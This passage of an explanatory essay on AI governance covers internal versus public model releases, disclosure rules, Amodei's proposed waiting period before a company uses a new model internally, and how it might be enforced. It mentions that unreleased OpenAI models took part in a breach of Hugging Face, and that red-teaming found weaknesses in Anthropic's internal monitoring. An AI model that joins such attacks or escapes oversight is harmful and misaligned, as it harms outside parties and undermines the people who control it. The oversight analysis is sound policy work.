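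How much this matters depends on how much progress the company makes during the delay. The pace METR calculated from Anthropic's August figures is nearly double the earlier one. At that pace, a company that kept a model from the public for 24 weeks would make as much progress in that time as it would have made in about 47 weeks at the earlier pace.

The essay therefore advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. If a model can nearly or fully automate AI research, the essay recommends releasing it to the public before the company uses it for its own research.

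Rivals could then use the new model for research too, or distil it. The essay suggests blocking such requests with filters, as Anthropic does. But this partly defeats the purpose, because if only the company's own version can help with AI research, a gap remains in the ability that AI Futures Notes presents as most worrying. Outsiders would at least see how capable the model was at everything else.

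### What this means for defenders

Defenders get a head start only if they have better models than attackers do. In 2025 AI Frontiers recommended using the months before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to repair flaws. AI Futures Notes concedes that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the near term, but considers the effect over one to five years unclear and the long-term effect probably bad. It allows that a permanently large gap between internal and public models might be the best protection against misuse, because defenders would always have the stronger model. But this would have serious drawbacks, and society would be less prepared if a much stronger model suddenly became public anyway.

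The essay seems to understate the risk of releasing Mythos Preview early. Its author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released the model soon after training it, because the risk of a global catastrophe was low. But the risk of a wave of attacks on hospitals would also be a good reason to wait, even though such attacks would fall well short of a global catastrophe. Mozilla needed time to fix the Firefox flaws it found with Mythos Preview, and an immediate release would have given attackers the same tool before the fixes were ready.

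The benefit of waiting also runs out. Open-source repairs under Project Glasswing were still far behind after 30 weeks, mainly because there were too few people to make them, so a longer delay would have widened the gap without helping much.

The autumn 2026 releases avoided much of this conflict because companies soon released the models to the public and limited only their strongest hacking abilities to vetted users. Withholding a whole model is harder to justify when filters can block just its dangerous abilities.

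### Laws that begin at release

AI Futures Notes lists California's SB 53 among the laws that might delay public releases without slowing internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a report before releasing a frontier model, covering the model's catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators played in assessing them. The company can keep using the model for research while it prepares the report.

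This criticism is only partly fair to SB 53. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and to send the state a summary of their assessments every three months. New York's RAISE Act has similar rules. The European Union's code of practice calls for AI developers to describe how they use a model to develop or test other models. But these rules do not specify which facts about internal models a company has to report, or which of them it has to make public. The release report probably causes little delay, since the leading companies already publish long safety reports.

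The essay also raises the concern that making companies pay for the harm their models cause would slow only public releases, because internal use doesn't harm outsiders directly. In a counterexample from the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models took part in the breach of Hugging Face. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei supports liability alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

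### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of facts that companies should report about the models they use for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining their own systems. The list includes models that are also on sale, because a public model can do damage too if it has access to a company's training systems. They would start with four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees some?
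- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training systems does a human expert review, and how?

A company would report on its internal use of models whenever that use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. It would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. The trigger for significant changes matters more than the fixed schedule, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 42 days after it started using the model, and a quarterly report could easily have missed that whole period.

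Some disclosures could intensify competition. If a company revealed that it had moved many of its chips from serving customers to internal research, its rivals might do the same, so Charnock and colleagues would keep such figures confidential. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's measurements would help competitors, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. At least one company can evidently publish despite that disadvantage, although OpenAI chose what to publish and when.

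Charnock and colleagues think companies have little reason to mislead in these reports, because a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic, since the record can only be used that way if somebody finds out the truth. Giving outsiders direct access works better. David Rein, a METR employee, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses, which Anthropic could not have included in a report of its own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

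### A wait before building the next model

Disclosure lets outsiders see the gap but doesn't slow the work behind it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace.

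In November Amodei proposed requiring a company that trains a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. He wants to prevent a cycle in which each AI builds its successor without people understanding or controlling the process. The rule applies to use in research, so a company could apparently sell the model to the public during the wait. That would be close to the order of release that AI Futures Notes prefers.

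The wait delays research by less than its full length, because the company keeps working with the previous model. Suppose a new model would make research *r* times as fast, and the company has to wait *W* days to use it. During the wait it does *W* days of work at the old speed, instead of the *rW* it could have done with the new model. Making up the difference at the new speed takes *W*(1 − 1/*r*) days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays research by 30 days. If it makes research only 25% faster, the delay is 12 days. The delay recurs with each generation of models, and it grows as AI becomes more useful for research, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow AI development.

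The two middle columns show estimates of the total effect from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and the last column shows those from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
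|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Both groups used forecasting models from the AI Futures Project, so their agreement adds little confidence. Lifland also says the uncertainty is high, and assumes that the wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement.

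Gould and Bostock object that these delays are far shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. That is a fair complaint if delay is the only aim, but a waiting period also gives people time to test a model before it works on the company's own systems. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, so even a two-week wait would allow 14 times as much time for testing.

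### Loopholes and opponents

A company might avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none "significantly" better than the last. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this. The developer files a fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor, and may use that version only for safety tests until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A version counts as new if it is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements are counted together. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, and the auditor could allow early use in an emergency.

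David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that the fixed costs would not work for the many small models that businesses customise. This may be true of audits and risk assessments if they applied to everybody. But the argument is a weak objection to the waiting period, which would apply only to models well ahead of earlier ones, and few start-ups build those.

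In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's later proposal partly meets this objection, because a government agency would control how long companies wait. But until Congress passes a law, each company decides for itself.

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks the overall plan is far too weak. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China, because he expects that making superintelligence safe would take many years, much longer than the US lead. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Both can support a measure like a two- or three-month wait, since it would probably use up only part of the American lead.

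Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A short trial is roughly what one would expect without a law. Amodei said the company might lengthen it.

Anthropic has also done something close to what AI Futures Notes advised. It delayed its next training run, pushed back the full internal use of another model, and paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lifland estimates that the training delay alone puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security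 problems in its internal systems, which makes its unreleased models harder to steal regardless of the pace of research.

Outsiders can see whether a company waits to launch a model, but not whether its researchers are already using it. Enforcing a waiting period therefore requires inspectors inside the company who can see records of which models staff use and for what. Anthropic has given METR's evaluators access much like an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to do the same. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws.
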